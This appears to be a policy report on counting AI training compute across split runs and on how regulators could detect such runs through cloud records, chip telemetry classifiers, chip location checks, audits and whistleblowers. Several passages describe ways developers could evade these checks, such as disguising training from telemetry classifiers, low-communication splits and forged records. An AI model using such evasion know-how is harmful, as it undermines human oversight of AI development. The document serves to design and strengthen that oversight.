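| What joins the pieces | One company | Four partners with a common plan | Four strangers in turn |
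|---|---|---|---|
| The resulting model and its ancestors | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Common control | 1.5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Coordination between sites | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 |
| One owner's use within a year | 1.5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |

To count by model, an investigator starts from the finished weights, traces every piece of training that shaped them, and adds each piece once. The European threshold works largely this way.

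Counting compute by model requires the model's full training history, which may not exist in any one place. The operator of a site that performed 4 × 10^25 FLOP cannot tell from its own records whether the weights later received more training elsewhere. Counting by model also leaves out systems in which several models answer a question together but keep separate weights.

The rule would burden people who adapt large models. Suppose a hospital adjusts the finished model to its own patient records, using 10^20 FLOP. The adjusted model's total is just over 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, although the hospital contributed less than a millionth of it. A sensible rule would therefore exempt anyone who contributes less than a set minimum from a frontier developer's duties.

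The European Commission sets its minimum at a third of the original model's compute. For the example model, that is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so an unrelated company could add five times the European threshold without becoming the provider. A fixed minimum, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047 or the 10^23 FLOP that MIRI's draft allows for older models, does not grow with the original model. But lawmakers would have to raise it as computing gets cheaper, or it would gradually cover ordinary fine-tuning.

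### Counting by owner

A common-control rule adds up the compute used by companies that belong to the same group. In the example, it would stop a company from lowering its total by placing each site in a different subsidiary. It would not combine the totals of four independent partners, even if they signed a contract to build one model.

Tax law has a detailed version of this test. Under a typical tax treaty, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as a branch or a factory. Places used only for preparatory or auxiliary work, such as storage, are usually exempt. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, wanted to stop companies from breaking up one business into small operations that each qualified for the exemption. The OECD's *Preventing the Artificial Avoidance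 of Permanent Establishment Status, Action 7* (2015) set out the changes, and the OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Tax Treaty Related Measures to Prevent BEPS* put them into treaty form. (BEPS stands for base erosion and profit shifting, which covers ways of moving profits out of a country's reach.)

Under the convention's anti-fragmentation rule, a company can lose the exemption if it or a closely related company also does business elsewhere in the country. The rule applies only if one of the places is already a permanent establishment or the combined activities go beyond preparatory work. The activities must also be "complementary functions that are part of a cohesive business operation". Companies are closely related if one controls the other or the same owner controls both, and a shareholding above 50% is always enough.

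Pre-training and reinforcement learning fit the idea of complementary functions well, and four subsidiaries of one developer would pass the ownership test. However, copying the OECD rule directly would not join any of the example's sites, because it combines activities only within the same country. That limit makes sense in a treaty about whether a country may tax the business done there, but a rule for split runs needs to combine sites in different countries. The convention also lets countries opt out of the anti-fragmentation rule, and a training rule with the same option would leave gaps wherever a host state used it.

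The 50% test can also miss joint ventures. If four institutions each own a quarter of a joint venture, none of them is closely related to it on shareholding alone. The venture would still count as one owner if it ran all the sites, but not if each partner kept its own machines.

Adding up computing by owner can also combine unrelated training runs. A company that trains 12 unrelated models with 10^25 FLOP each has used 1.2 × 10^26 in total, as much as the example's pre-training, though no single model used close to that much. American bank regulators have looked for more than a common owner. In 2012 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, described an earlier ruling about a person who owned three companies with separate accounts and regularly used money from one company's account to pay the others' expenses. The closest equivalent in training would be a group whose companies pass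 weights or updates to one another, and a common-control rule could require evidence of this before adding their computing together.

### Counting by coordination

A coordination rule adds up the compute of all sites that work on the same job, whoever owns them. It would cover the four partners in the example. It can also apply during a run, before anyone has a finished model to trace. It would not cover the strangers who train in turn, or expert models that separate owners train without contact and someone else later combines.

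Lawmakers would have to decide when separate sites count as working together. A fast link is the easiest sign to measure, but it's a poor test now that replicas can exchange updates only rarely. Google's four-region run used links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, far below the 25 Gbit/s in MIRI's definition. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Ramiah and colleagues' warning that restrictions on networking are of "increasingly questionable" use. MIRI's phrase about performing workloads together avoids this problem because it depends on the job rather than the speed of the connection.

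But many computers perform workloads together without training AI. At its peak, the protein-simulation project Folding@home had roughly 150 times the capacity of 16 H100s. If its volunteers' graphics chips count as AI chips, the network would have been a covered cluster under MIRI's definition. The computers of a group of hospitals that trained a small diagnostic model together could also be a covered cluster.

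*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also reports a broader objection from Mueller, who describes AI compute as "just distributed computing". He argues that governing it as a general capability would require total control over the infrastructure for distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. This is a good argument against a rule that counts machines together merely because they cooperate. It is weaker against a rule that applies only when the sites update the same model and their combined training passes a high threshold. Such a rule would cover the example but not Folding@home or the hospitals. To apply it, a regulator would have to know what the sites are computing, not just that they are connected.

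### Counting over a period

A time window adds up one person's computing over a day, a month or a year. It suits cloud companies, which may know nothing about a customer's model. The total depends heavily on the window's length. In the example, the three main sites together perform 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so a 30-day window would count 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training. The window would have to be at least about 83 days long to count 10^26.

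American cash-reporting rules add up payments over different periods. The federal regulation *Aggregation* (eCFR) requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's domestic branches count together. An interim rule from FinCEN set a longer period for other businesses that receive cash, requiring them to add later payments to the first one for up to a year.

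The rule for carrying cash across the border, as reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1010*, normally adds up what a person moves in one calendar day, but it extends the period to "one or more days" if the purpose is to evade reporting. A compute rule could likewise use a fixed period for ordinary customers, which would keep their records manageable, and extend it for a customer who spread out a job to stay below the limit.

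The bank rule would work less well for the example than for cash. Each bank adds up only the transactions at its own domestic branches, but the example uses sites in four countries and perhaps four cloud companies. The duty also depends on what the bank knows, so a cloud company under a similar rule might prefer not to ask who its customers were. Rewording the rule would not fix a further problem with counting only recent activity. A deposit from two years ago has little bearing on the size of today's, but training from two years ago is still in the weights, so a time window that leaves it out does so for administrative convenience.

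A time window would also unintentionally burden steady customers. The company with 12 unrelated models would reach 10^26 FLOP if it trained one a month. So passing a windowed limit seems a better reason to ask a customer what it is doing than to impose a frontier developer's full duties on it.

### Banning splits made to evade a rule

The structuring offence in American banking law depends on intent. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids anyone to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" a reporting requirement. It also covers people who help and attempts that fail. Because it applies to transactions with "one or more" institutions, it can reach a customer who uses several banks, even if no single bank has enough transactions to add up. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender commits the offence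 while breaking another federal law or as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

Suppose a law required cloud companies to report any customer who used more than 10^26 FLOP, and the developer in the example rented each site from a different company. If the developer's emails showed that it had split the work to avoid a report, a similar ban would make it liable even though no cloud company had seen it use more than 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A cloud salesperson who knowingly helped could be liable too. If the developer had split the work because no site had enough electricity, it would have committed no offence.

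A ban on splitting runs with intent to evade the threshold therefore places the lightest burden on innocent developers, but it does not cover most split runs. Prosecutors would also face cases of mixed motives, where a developer needed more power and was glad to avoid a report. Developers might have to keep records of why they chose each site, and cautious cloud companies might turn away customers whose plans looked unusual.

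A larger limitation of the analogy with cash is that splitting a training run does not keep it below the European and Californian thresholds, whereas two deposits of $6,000 at different banks can keep a customer below a limit that one deposit of $12,000 would exceed. A structuring offence would therefore add little to those thresholds. It would be more useful alongside limits on clusters or cloud customers. The American offence also concerns domestic banks and businesses, and a separate provision covers cash that crosses the border, so a version for computing would need its own wording for foreign sites.

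MIRI's draft instead makes intent part of a duty on states, which may not break up or reassign chips to avoid registering a cluster. Small stocks of chips may stay unregistered only if nobody combines them into a covered cluster, uses them for prohibited training or rotates them among sites "to defeat monitoring". These provisions apply to hardware, so a state could violate them before any training began.

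### Strangers, merged models and borrowed data

If four unconnected developers train the example model in turn, its total training compute after each stage is 4 × 10^25, 8 × 10^25, 1.2 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The third developer takes it past California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It seems fair to give the duties to that developer and to any later developer who adds enough compute, since the earlier ones could not know what others would do with their weights.

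The minimum contribution determines whether the rule covers the developer who does the reinforcement learning. As with DeepSeek-R1, this last stage adds a quarter to the existing compute, which is too little to meet the European Commission's one-third test. An absolute minimum, such as 10^24 FLOP, would include it. Later developers would also need to know how much compute earlier developers had used. A law could require anyone who publishes the weights of a large model to publish its cumulative training compute. This would take little extra work because the developer already needs the figure to check its own duties.

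MIRI's draft does not specify how to add successive runs by different people. Four strangers could argue that each had conducted a separate run. That argument would fail in the example because the limits are low and every stage is far above 10^24 FLOP, but it could succeed for smaller additions.

A ban that counted every ancestor's compute would make even a tiny adjustment to many existing open models illegal. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of their developers had published the weights. The draft therefore starts a new count for models that predate the treaty and bans only further training above 10^23 FLOP. If the example model had been among them, a developer could have added up to 1/1,500 of its original compute. Scher and colleagues reason that states cannot stop people from using public weights but can stop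 large modifications. As a result, the draft would permit people to adjust an old model but ban an equally capable new one.

Counting a shared base once gets harder when several countries report the compute behind a merged model. Suppose three countries start from a shared base that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Each spends another 3 × 10^25 on its own copy, and they merge the copies. The correct total is 1.2 × 10^26. Each country would truthfully report 6 × 10^25 for its copy, and adding those reports gives 1.8 × 10^26, because the base is counted three times. A rule that counts the compute used to train a model's ancestors therefore needs records of individual pieces of training, so that a regulator can recognise the same piece in several reports.

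Merging can also take almost no work. If a hobbyist spends perhaps a few minutes averaging the weights of two unrelated open models of 7 × 10^25 FLOP each, the result has a total of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A minimum contribution would exempt the hobbyist, but it would also exempt a company that had arranged for two partners to train those models so that it could merge them. Lawmakers could deal with both cases if they counted compute by model and denied the exemption to anyone who took part in a common plan.

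Synthetic data raises the question of how far back to go. Suppose a developer uses the example model to write 10^12 tokens of training text for a much smaller model. At about two operations per parameter per token, the writing takes:

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

The developer ordered that work for the smaller model and can count it. If the rule also counted the training of the model that wrote the text, it would add 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to the smaller model's total, and the smaller model would count as a frontier model regardless of its abilities. Much of the text on the web now comes from language models, so a rule that traced all training data to its source would join nearly every new model to many older ones.

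Counting the compute used to write the text and nothing further back, as the European guidelines do, is more workable, although it leaves the gap for distillation described earlier. The count in MIRI's draft is narrower. Writing text for another model probably falls outside the draft's definition of a training run, because it does not optimise any parameters. The draft might still control the practice through its list of approved methods for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

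### The whole run or a share?

In the example, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would apply in all four host states if each counted the whole run, but in none of them if each counted only the computing on its own territory.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) answered the same question for a power line in *Umweltanwalt von Kärnten v Kärntner Landesregierung* (2009). An Italian company wanted to connect the Italian and Austrian grids with a line that would run for about 41 kilometres in Italy and 7.4 kilometres in Austria. An EU directive required an environmental assessment for high-voltage overhead lines longer than 15 kilometres. The government of the Austrian province of Carinthia decided that it did not need to carry one out, because the Austrian section was too short. The province's environment ombudsman challenged the decision.

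The court sided with the ombudsman. It held that nobody could get around the directive's purpose by splitting up a project, and that ignoring the part in another country would seriously weaken the directive. Austria therefore had to count the full 48.4 kilometres when it decided whether to require an assessment, even though the directive had no express provision for cross-border lines. The assessment that followed concerned the part of the project in Austria.

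Separating the size test from the resulting duties works well for part of the example. Each host state would compare the whole 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP with its own threshold, so the thresholds could differ. It would then inspect the site on its own territory, where it can examine the chips and the security of any weights stored there.

The comparison with a power line fails in several ways, though. Italy and Austria were bound by the same directive and the same court, but the four host states may share neither. The power company applied to the Carinthian authorities with a route that anyone could measure, while the operator of a training site may not know how many other sites there are. A line also affects the land it crosses, so each country can assess its own section. A model's risks are not tied to the country where a replica ran, and nobody can evaluate one site's share of the model's abilities.

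For duties that concern the whole model, such as testing it before release, it would make sense for one state to take the lead and share the results. The coordinator's home state is the obvious candidate if it has a suitable law. Otherwise a host state could lead. The directive in the Kärnten case is a modest precedent for sharing information, since it requires a state to inform its neighbours about projects likely to affect them significantly.

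MIRI's draft gives much of this work to a central technical body. Each member state must prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from conducting a banned run, and must report smaller runs above 10^22 FLOP to the body before they start, with an estimate of the total compute. The draft doesn't specify which state reports a run that several states host. If four states each reported the full 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP of the same run and the body added the figures, it would get 6 × 10^26. To avoid this, each report could give the local share, the run's total and an identifier that all the sites use.

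Counting the whole training run matters most when some of the host countries stay outside an agreement. If two of the example's four countries did so, the members' shares would total at most 8 × 10^25 FLOP, below a threshold of 10^26, even though the model would be the same. The members could count the computing done in the other two countries but could not inspect it. They could, however, refuse to let a large local site start work until the coordinator had declared the run's total compute and named the other sites.

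A state that hosts a small part of a run might overreach if counting the whole run gave it full authority. Requiring a minimum local share would prevent that, but the minimum would have to be small. If volunteers in 100 countries contributed equally to the example run, each country would host 1% of the work, and a 2% minimum would leave no host state able to act.

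## Could inspectors find a split run and prove that it is one?

Inspectors could probably find a run split across a few large cloud data centres if the cloud companies pooled their records of big jobs, but so far this is mostly a proposal. Inspectors would need further evidence, such as the developer's files or a witness, to prove that the sites trained one model. A site in a country that refuses to cooperate is much harder to investigate.

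An inspector has to find the sites, recognise that the chips there are training a model, and link the sites to one run. A tool that helps with one of these tasks may not help with the others. A satellite image may show a new data centre but not what its chips compute. A cloud bill shows how much computing one customer bought, but not whether the same model was also trained elsewhere.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking what developers declare from making sure that nothing goes undeclared, as Erben and colleagues do. It adds that a developer with something to hide would choose the method of evasion that inspectors are least able to detect, so a verification system's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part.

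### What one cloud company can see

Rented sites are the easiest to monitor. A customer has to reserve chips in advance, and the cloud company then bills for them and watches the equipment for faults. Heim and colleagues conclude that companies can use this information to estimate how much computing a job uses and judge whether it is large-scale training. Without access to the customer's code and data, the companies cannot learn what data a model trained on or whether the developer tested it for safety. The researchers see precedents in airlines and banks, which governments already require to keep records and check identities.

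*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such records as usable today. It cites software that used measurements such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But each company's records cover only its own customers and omit chips that a developer owns, so in the previous section's four-country example, perhaps no company's records would show the full 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

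### Combining the reports

Seferis and Fist propose a way to combine what the companies know. Their case that it would work depends on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training.
2. These companies can record each job's hardware, duration, network speed, data traffic and energy use without reading the customer's code.
3. They know who their customers are.
4. They report large jobs, and the customers behind them, to one another or to a central body.
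5. A developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months.

Under the last assumption, Seferis and Fist have a more modest goal than making secret training impossible. They would count it as a success if a developer had to spread a run over three years or more, because by then other models would have overtaken its model.

Each cloud company first sorts its jobs. If a customer declares a job as training, the company records it as such. Otherwise it compares three figures with set limits: the job's total operations, its operations per second, and the speed of the links between its machines. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three limits, as potential training if it exceeds one or two, and as something else if it exceeds none. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 for a single job, so that companies still record a piece that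 uses only a hundredth of the legal threshold. They accept that this will flag many innocent jobs.

The next stage covers all of one customer's flagged jobs, including those booked but not started. It adds up the compute of jobs that follow one another. It also adds up the compute of jobs that run at the same time, if they exchange more than a set amount of data, and then checks combinations of both kinds. A customer is due for inspection if the total exceeds the legal threshold, or if the jobs' combined speed could train a frontier model within three or four years.

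That speed test is strict, because a site needs to average only about 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second to perform 10^26 in three years. Each of the three main sites in the four-country example averages 4.6 × 10^18, so each would attract attention on its own, perhaps as soon as the customer booked the chips.

When jobs run simultaneously, the method relies on the traffic between replicas. The example model has 400 billion parameters, so one full exchange at 2 bytes per parameter is 800 gigabytes. An exchange at each of a million training steps would total 800,000 terabytes. A low-communication method that cut this by a factor of a thousand would still leave 800 terabytes. Seferis and Fist expect monitors to notice such amounts, especially because the exchanges come at regular intervals.

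### Conditions for success and failure

Seferis and Fist's argument depends on its assumptions. They did not test the method on real cloud records or on a split run, and they note that public datasets of cloud workloads do not represent frontier training.

The assumption about the number of companies is reasonable for the largest runs but weaker at the lower European threshold, because more companies could supply that much computing. Shared reporting is the weakest of the five assumptions. Seferis and Fist say that companies have only partly adopted it, and that the main obstacle is political, since the United States, the European Union and China would have to cooperate. They hope cloud companies might start voluntarily.

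The method also groups jobs by customer, which works when one developer rents every site and the companies identify it correctly. Members of a consortium such as Project Tapestry would be separate customers, so a central body would also have to look for links between customers.

Heavy traffic between two training sites is also now weak evidence of wrongdoing, because large developers have begun to link their data centres openly. Seferis and Fist, who reason that a normal training job exchanges no data with the outside world, wrote before this change. Such traffic is still a good reason for inspectors to ask questions.

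Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method fails if the parts of a run can train with almost no communication. Their example is a mixture of experts whose parts train independently before a developer combines them. Detection would be harder still if each part could be small. Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo, described earlier, already work roughly this way, though far below the frontier. Seferis and Fist want governments to follow this research closely, and they think that if it succeeds, it might become necessary to build verification into the chips.

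### Recognising training from chip measurements

All of this depends on whether each company can recognise training on its own machines, even when a customer disguises it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether simple measurements are enough. NVIDIA chips already report nine of them, such as power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. Reading them once a second doesn't slow the job and reveals nothing about the model's weights or data.

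The researchers recorded 1,404 jobs on nine kinds of chip. Of these, 867 trained a model, and the researchers had tried to disguise 421 of those. Another 352 jobs ran finished models (inference), and 185 did other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. The researchers then built a classifier from 400 decision trees, each of which votes on whether the measurements come from training.

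The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. Training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference, and so more energy, which gives the classifier a physical difference to detect. A developer can move this extra work around but can't train without it.

In harder tests, Rahman and Tajdari left one family of disguises out of the classifier's training examples and then tested it on that family. It still recognised at least 99.6% of the disguised training that ran on several chips at once. It did worst against disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier in detail, catching between 43% and 87% of them when it had not seen the particular disguise before. The researchers compare this case to a developer that has stolen the regulator's detector.

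These results are encouraging for monitoring rented chips, but the largest tests used only eight chips, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands. False alarms would also be a problem in a busy data centre, because the classifier misclassified about 3% of other work as training. If 10 of 1,000 jobs were training, it would flag almost all of the 10 and about 30 of the others, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be wrong. Monitoring each job for longer might reduce false alarms, unless the classifier misclassifies the same job every time.

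The measurements also have to be genuine. Rahman and Tajdari list three things that an inspector must be able to trust:

- Nobody has altered the readings on the chip.
- The readings reach the inspector unchanged.
- The monitoring software is the approved version.

An honest cloud company can largely ensure this, because it controls the machines that its customers rent. A developer that owns its chips controls the machines itself, so an inspector would need protected hardware. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough, because researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading manufacturers' security features.

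The classifier classifies activity on individual chips, so it should report training at all three of the example's main sites, but it wouldn't show that they were training the same model. It also detects training from updates to the weights, so it was not built to identify a site that only generates attempts for reinforcement learning.

### Linking the sites to one run

The developer's own files could provide the best evidence. Sites in a DiLoCo run have the same weights after each full synchronisation, whereas separately trained models would not have billions of identical weights by chance. One matching file proves little, since two companies may have downloaded the same public model, but a series of matching files saved at two sites over several weeks would be close to conclusive. Inspectors could not make this comparison for a pipeline run, where each site holds different layers, but those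 sites have to exchange data at every step.

Baker and colleagues describe another possible test, in which inspectors pick random segments of a declared run and repeat them on chips they trust. Suppose a site claims to have trained a model alone, and hands over the weights it saved on Monday and on Tuesday. If inspectors start from Monday's weights and repeat the declared work, they should get roughly Tuesday's. If they don't, the site may have merged updates from elsewhere. The test could therefore expose a split run before anyone knew where the other sites were. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might fake the records, and that researchers haven't finished the tests that would catch this.

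Both checks require access to weights that may have cost billions of dollars to produce. Baker and colleagues suggest small, jointly guarded clusters where inspectors could run their tests and learn little beyond the result. Nobody has yet built such clusters to the standard that rival states would need.

Ordinary business records can also connect sites. Splitting a run does not reduce its total cost, and someone still has to pay every supplier. If one developer paid four cloud companies for the same period, its accounts would be evidence of a common project, even if no single invoice were large enough to attract notice. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits only as a supplement because a developer can forge documents, although forgery is riskier when employees might report it. Tax inspectors and courts already know how to examine accounts, so using this evidence requires no new technology.

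An inspector can act before proving that a run was split. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector first ask for clarification. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the inspector could open an investigation, demand closer monitoring and, if necessary, ask for the cluster to pause. This approach suits split runs because the developer usually has a lawful explanation and can show its training plan to confirm it.

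### Tracking the chips

Provider records and telemetry help only at sites inspectors know about. Inspectors could find other sites by tracking chips, which come from a few manufacturers. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and ownership of random samples of chips, from the factory until their destruction. MIRI's treaty plan would begin by locating a very large share of existing chips, so that few remained for a secret network. Tracking chips works for small sites as well as large ones, whereas satellite images are less useful when a developer spreads its chips over many ordinary buildings.

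No country is known to track all its AI chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each chip were as fast as an H100 and ran at 40% of its peak speed, together they could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, or three times the training compute of Grok 4. The chips probably belong to many different buyers, so this is an upper limit and not a sign that such a run is under way.

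A location check can reveal whether a chip is where its owner says it is. In the most promising version, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its signal, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the think tank IAPS, finds that manufacturers could probably add this soon, at fairly low cost, through software alone. It recommends combining the checks with a central registry of chips.

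Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, compared these timed-signal checks with physical and remote inspections, inventory software and satellite positioning. Only timed signals and physical inspections met all their criteria, one of the researchers told Tavenner. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. The researchers still want inspectors to follow up on suspicious results in person.

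The United States does not yet require location checks on exported chips. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities secretly put trackers in selected chip shipments. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. A House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

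Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's version was likely to include it. By October the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the defence act (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In mid-November the Chip Security Act was still one of three chip bills being considered for the Senate version.

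The Semiconductor Industry Association has disputed whether the checks are feasible, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA, a member of the association, has not publicly confirmed this.

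Even if it passes, the act may do little to expose split runs. The committee's text covers chips that go to or move within foreign countries, so it would exclude US sites. It would also let the Commerce Department accept alternatives to timed signals, including "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this wording does not require random or short-notice visits, so an owner could prepare for them. Above all, a location check cannot show what a chip is computing. A developer could register every chip, keep each one where it should be, and still use them all in one undeclared run.

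### Whistleblowers and inspectors

A large run involves many people who could report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors whom developers publicly credited for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably omit most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The other three are security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use.

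The layers that rely on people are closer to being ready. Governments already have intelligence services, and a whistleblower programme needs a safe channel, legal protection and perhaps a reward. Nobody knows how reliable these layers would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues add that AI systems may do more of the work of building models, which would leave fewer people to report a violation.

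American law offers whistleblowers limited help. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward and protect people who report violations of export controls. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) lists the House as its next stage. The bill could help expose chip smuggling, but a developer that trained across several sites with lawfully bought chips would not be violating export controls.

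Federal whistleblower protection specific to AI workers is also still a proposal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, so they do not protect people who report risks that no law covers yet. An engineer who revealed a split run would have a better claim to protection if the developer had broken a reporting duty. With Executive Order 14110 revoked, the United States has no federal training threshold that such a run could violate.

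Short-notice inspections could produce evidence to support a tip. Under MIRI's plan, the United States and China could inspect sites at random or whenever they suspected a hidden network, and evidence at one site might lead inspectors to the others. No treaty gives anyone this right today. The closest existing practice is for American export officials to visit some foreign buyers and check that controlled goods are where they should be.

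This table sets out what each tool could contribute and how far it had come by late 2026:

| Tool | Best use against a split run | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One cloud company's records | Measuring a customer's use and spotting likely training | In use for billing and maintenance |
| Shared reports between cloud companies | Adding up one customer's jobs | Mostly proposed |
| Classifier using chip measurements | Recognising training | Works in experiments; owners' chips would need protected hardware |
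| Comparing weights and repeating training | Proving that sites belong to one run | Needs further research and secure clusters |
| Chip registry | Finding sites and their owners | Proposed |
| Location checks | Finding missing chips | Trackers in some shipments; wider requirement before Congress |
| Whistleblower rewards | All three tasks | Chip-smuggling bill has passed the Senate |
| Financial audits | Linking sites through payments | Established for tax and accounting |
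| Short-notice inspections | Confirming a suspicion | Proposed for AI sites |
| National intelligence | All three tasks | In use, with unknown reliability |

### Are more sites easier or harder to detect?

MIRI argues that splitting a run makes it harder to hide. Under its proposed treaty, a developer that used only unregistered clusters would need tens of thousands of them, each with technicians to set it up and maintain it. Each additional site also requires more purchases and gives foreign intelligence services more chances to notice something. MIRI considers it impossible to guarantee that nobody involved would talk.

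A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose each person who works on a secret run has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If n people are involved, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.999^n

With 287 people, the number credited for GPT-4, this is about 25%. If the developer splits the run over four sites and each adds 100 people, it rises to about 50%. With 10,000 people, one for each of 10,000 small sites, it is above 99.9%.

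The calculation assumes that everybody involved knows enough to report something. A technician who repairs a server in a small office may not know what it computes, and only a few people at the centre may know about the plan to split the run. People's loyalty is also correlated, because colleagues influence one another and a state can put pressure on all of them at once. Adding sites therefore makes it more likely that somebody notices an odd purchase or building, but it does much less to increase the number of people who understand the whole run.

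A site that draws a third of the power also stands out less in satellite images and electricity records than a single large site would. Inspectors cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate modelling by power use alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way.

The evidence is also scattered. In the four-country example, an investigator might need invoices from one country, network records from another and an interview in a third, each under different laws. If the run used a single site, one court could compel most of this evidence. The Getty case showed how hard it can be to prove where even one company trained a model.

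How easily inspectors could find a split run depends on the size of the pieces. MIRI's argument is convincing for a network of tens of thousands of small sites, which a developer would need only if the rules covered everything larger. It is weaker for a run divided among a few big data centres, because such a run adds few people and suppliers. But governments can find data centres that large by other means, and if a cloud company runs them, it already knows who the customer is. Inspectors would therefore have the most trouble with a moderate number of medium-sized sites whose owners have no duty to report. Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility that thousands of household computers could train a dangerous model. Tools designed for AI chips would work less well against such a network, though it would probably still involve many people who could reveal it.

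### Sites in states outside an agreement

If a site is in a state that has joined no agreement and refuses to help, inspectors cannot enter the building, question the staff or attach sensors to the chips. National intelligence agencies may still detect the site, since they don't need the host's consent, but members of the agreement may be unwilling to reveal how they know. Members can act only on the chips, cloud companies and people they control.

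Member states are in a better position if part of the run takes place on their territory. Suppose only one of the example's three main sites is in a member state. That site performs 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but it receives updates from the others every round. If its records show three equal contributions, inspectors can estimate the total for pre-training at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP without seeing the foreign sites. Decoupled DiLoCo would make this easier, because it already tracks how many tokens each group of chips has processed. The members could then order the local site to stop sending and accepting updates, though the foreign sites could carry on with their own copies of the model.

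If the whole run takes place outside the member states, members have to rely on their influence over suppliers. When a cloud company headquartered in a member state operates the foreign site, its home government could require it to identify the customer and report the job, but the host state might forbid it to hand over the records. Heim and colleagues warn that strict oversight in a few countries could drive AI work to places with weaker rules, so they want as many states as possible to adopt the same system.

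Members may also have authority over people involved in the run. The coordinator may live in a member state, have money there or want to sell the model there. Former employees who have left the host state can give evidence without that state's permission.

Control over chips could prevent such runs from starting, but it does little about hardware that has already arrived. Baker and colleagues suggest that members use export controls and energy policy to keep AI chips concentrated in cooperative states, and put diplomatic or economic pressure on other states. Members could use a location check to detect that a chip had gone missing, and then refuse to sell its owner more chips.

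Stopping a chip remotely would require locks that manufacturers build into it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that mechanisms inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. It also warns that these plans depend on a few countries dominating chip production, and that their dominance may not last much longer than development and adoption would take.
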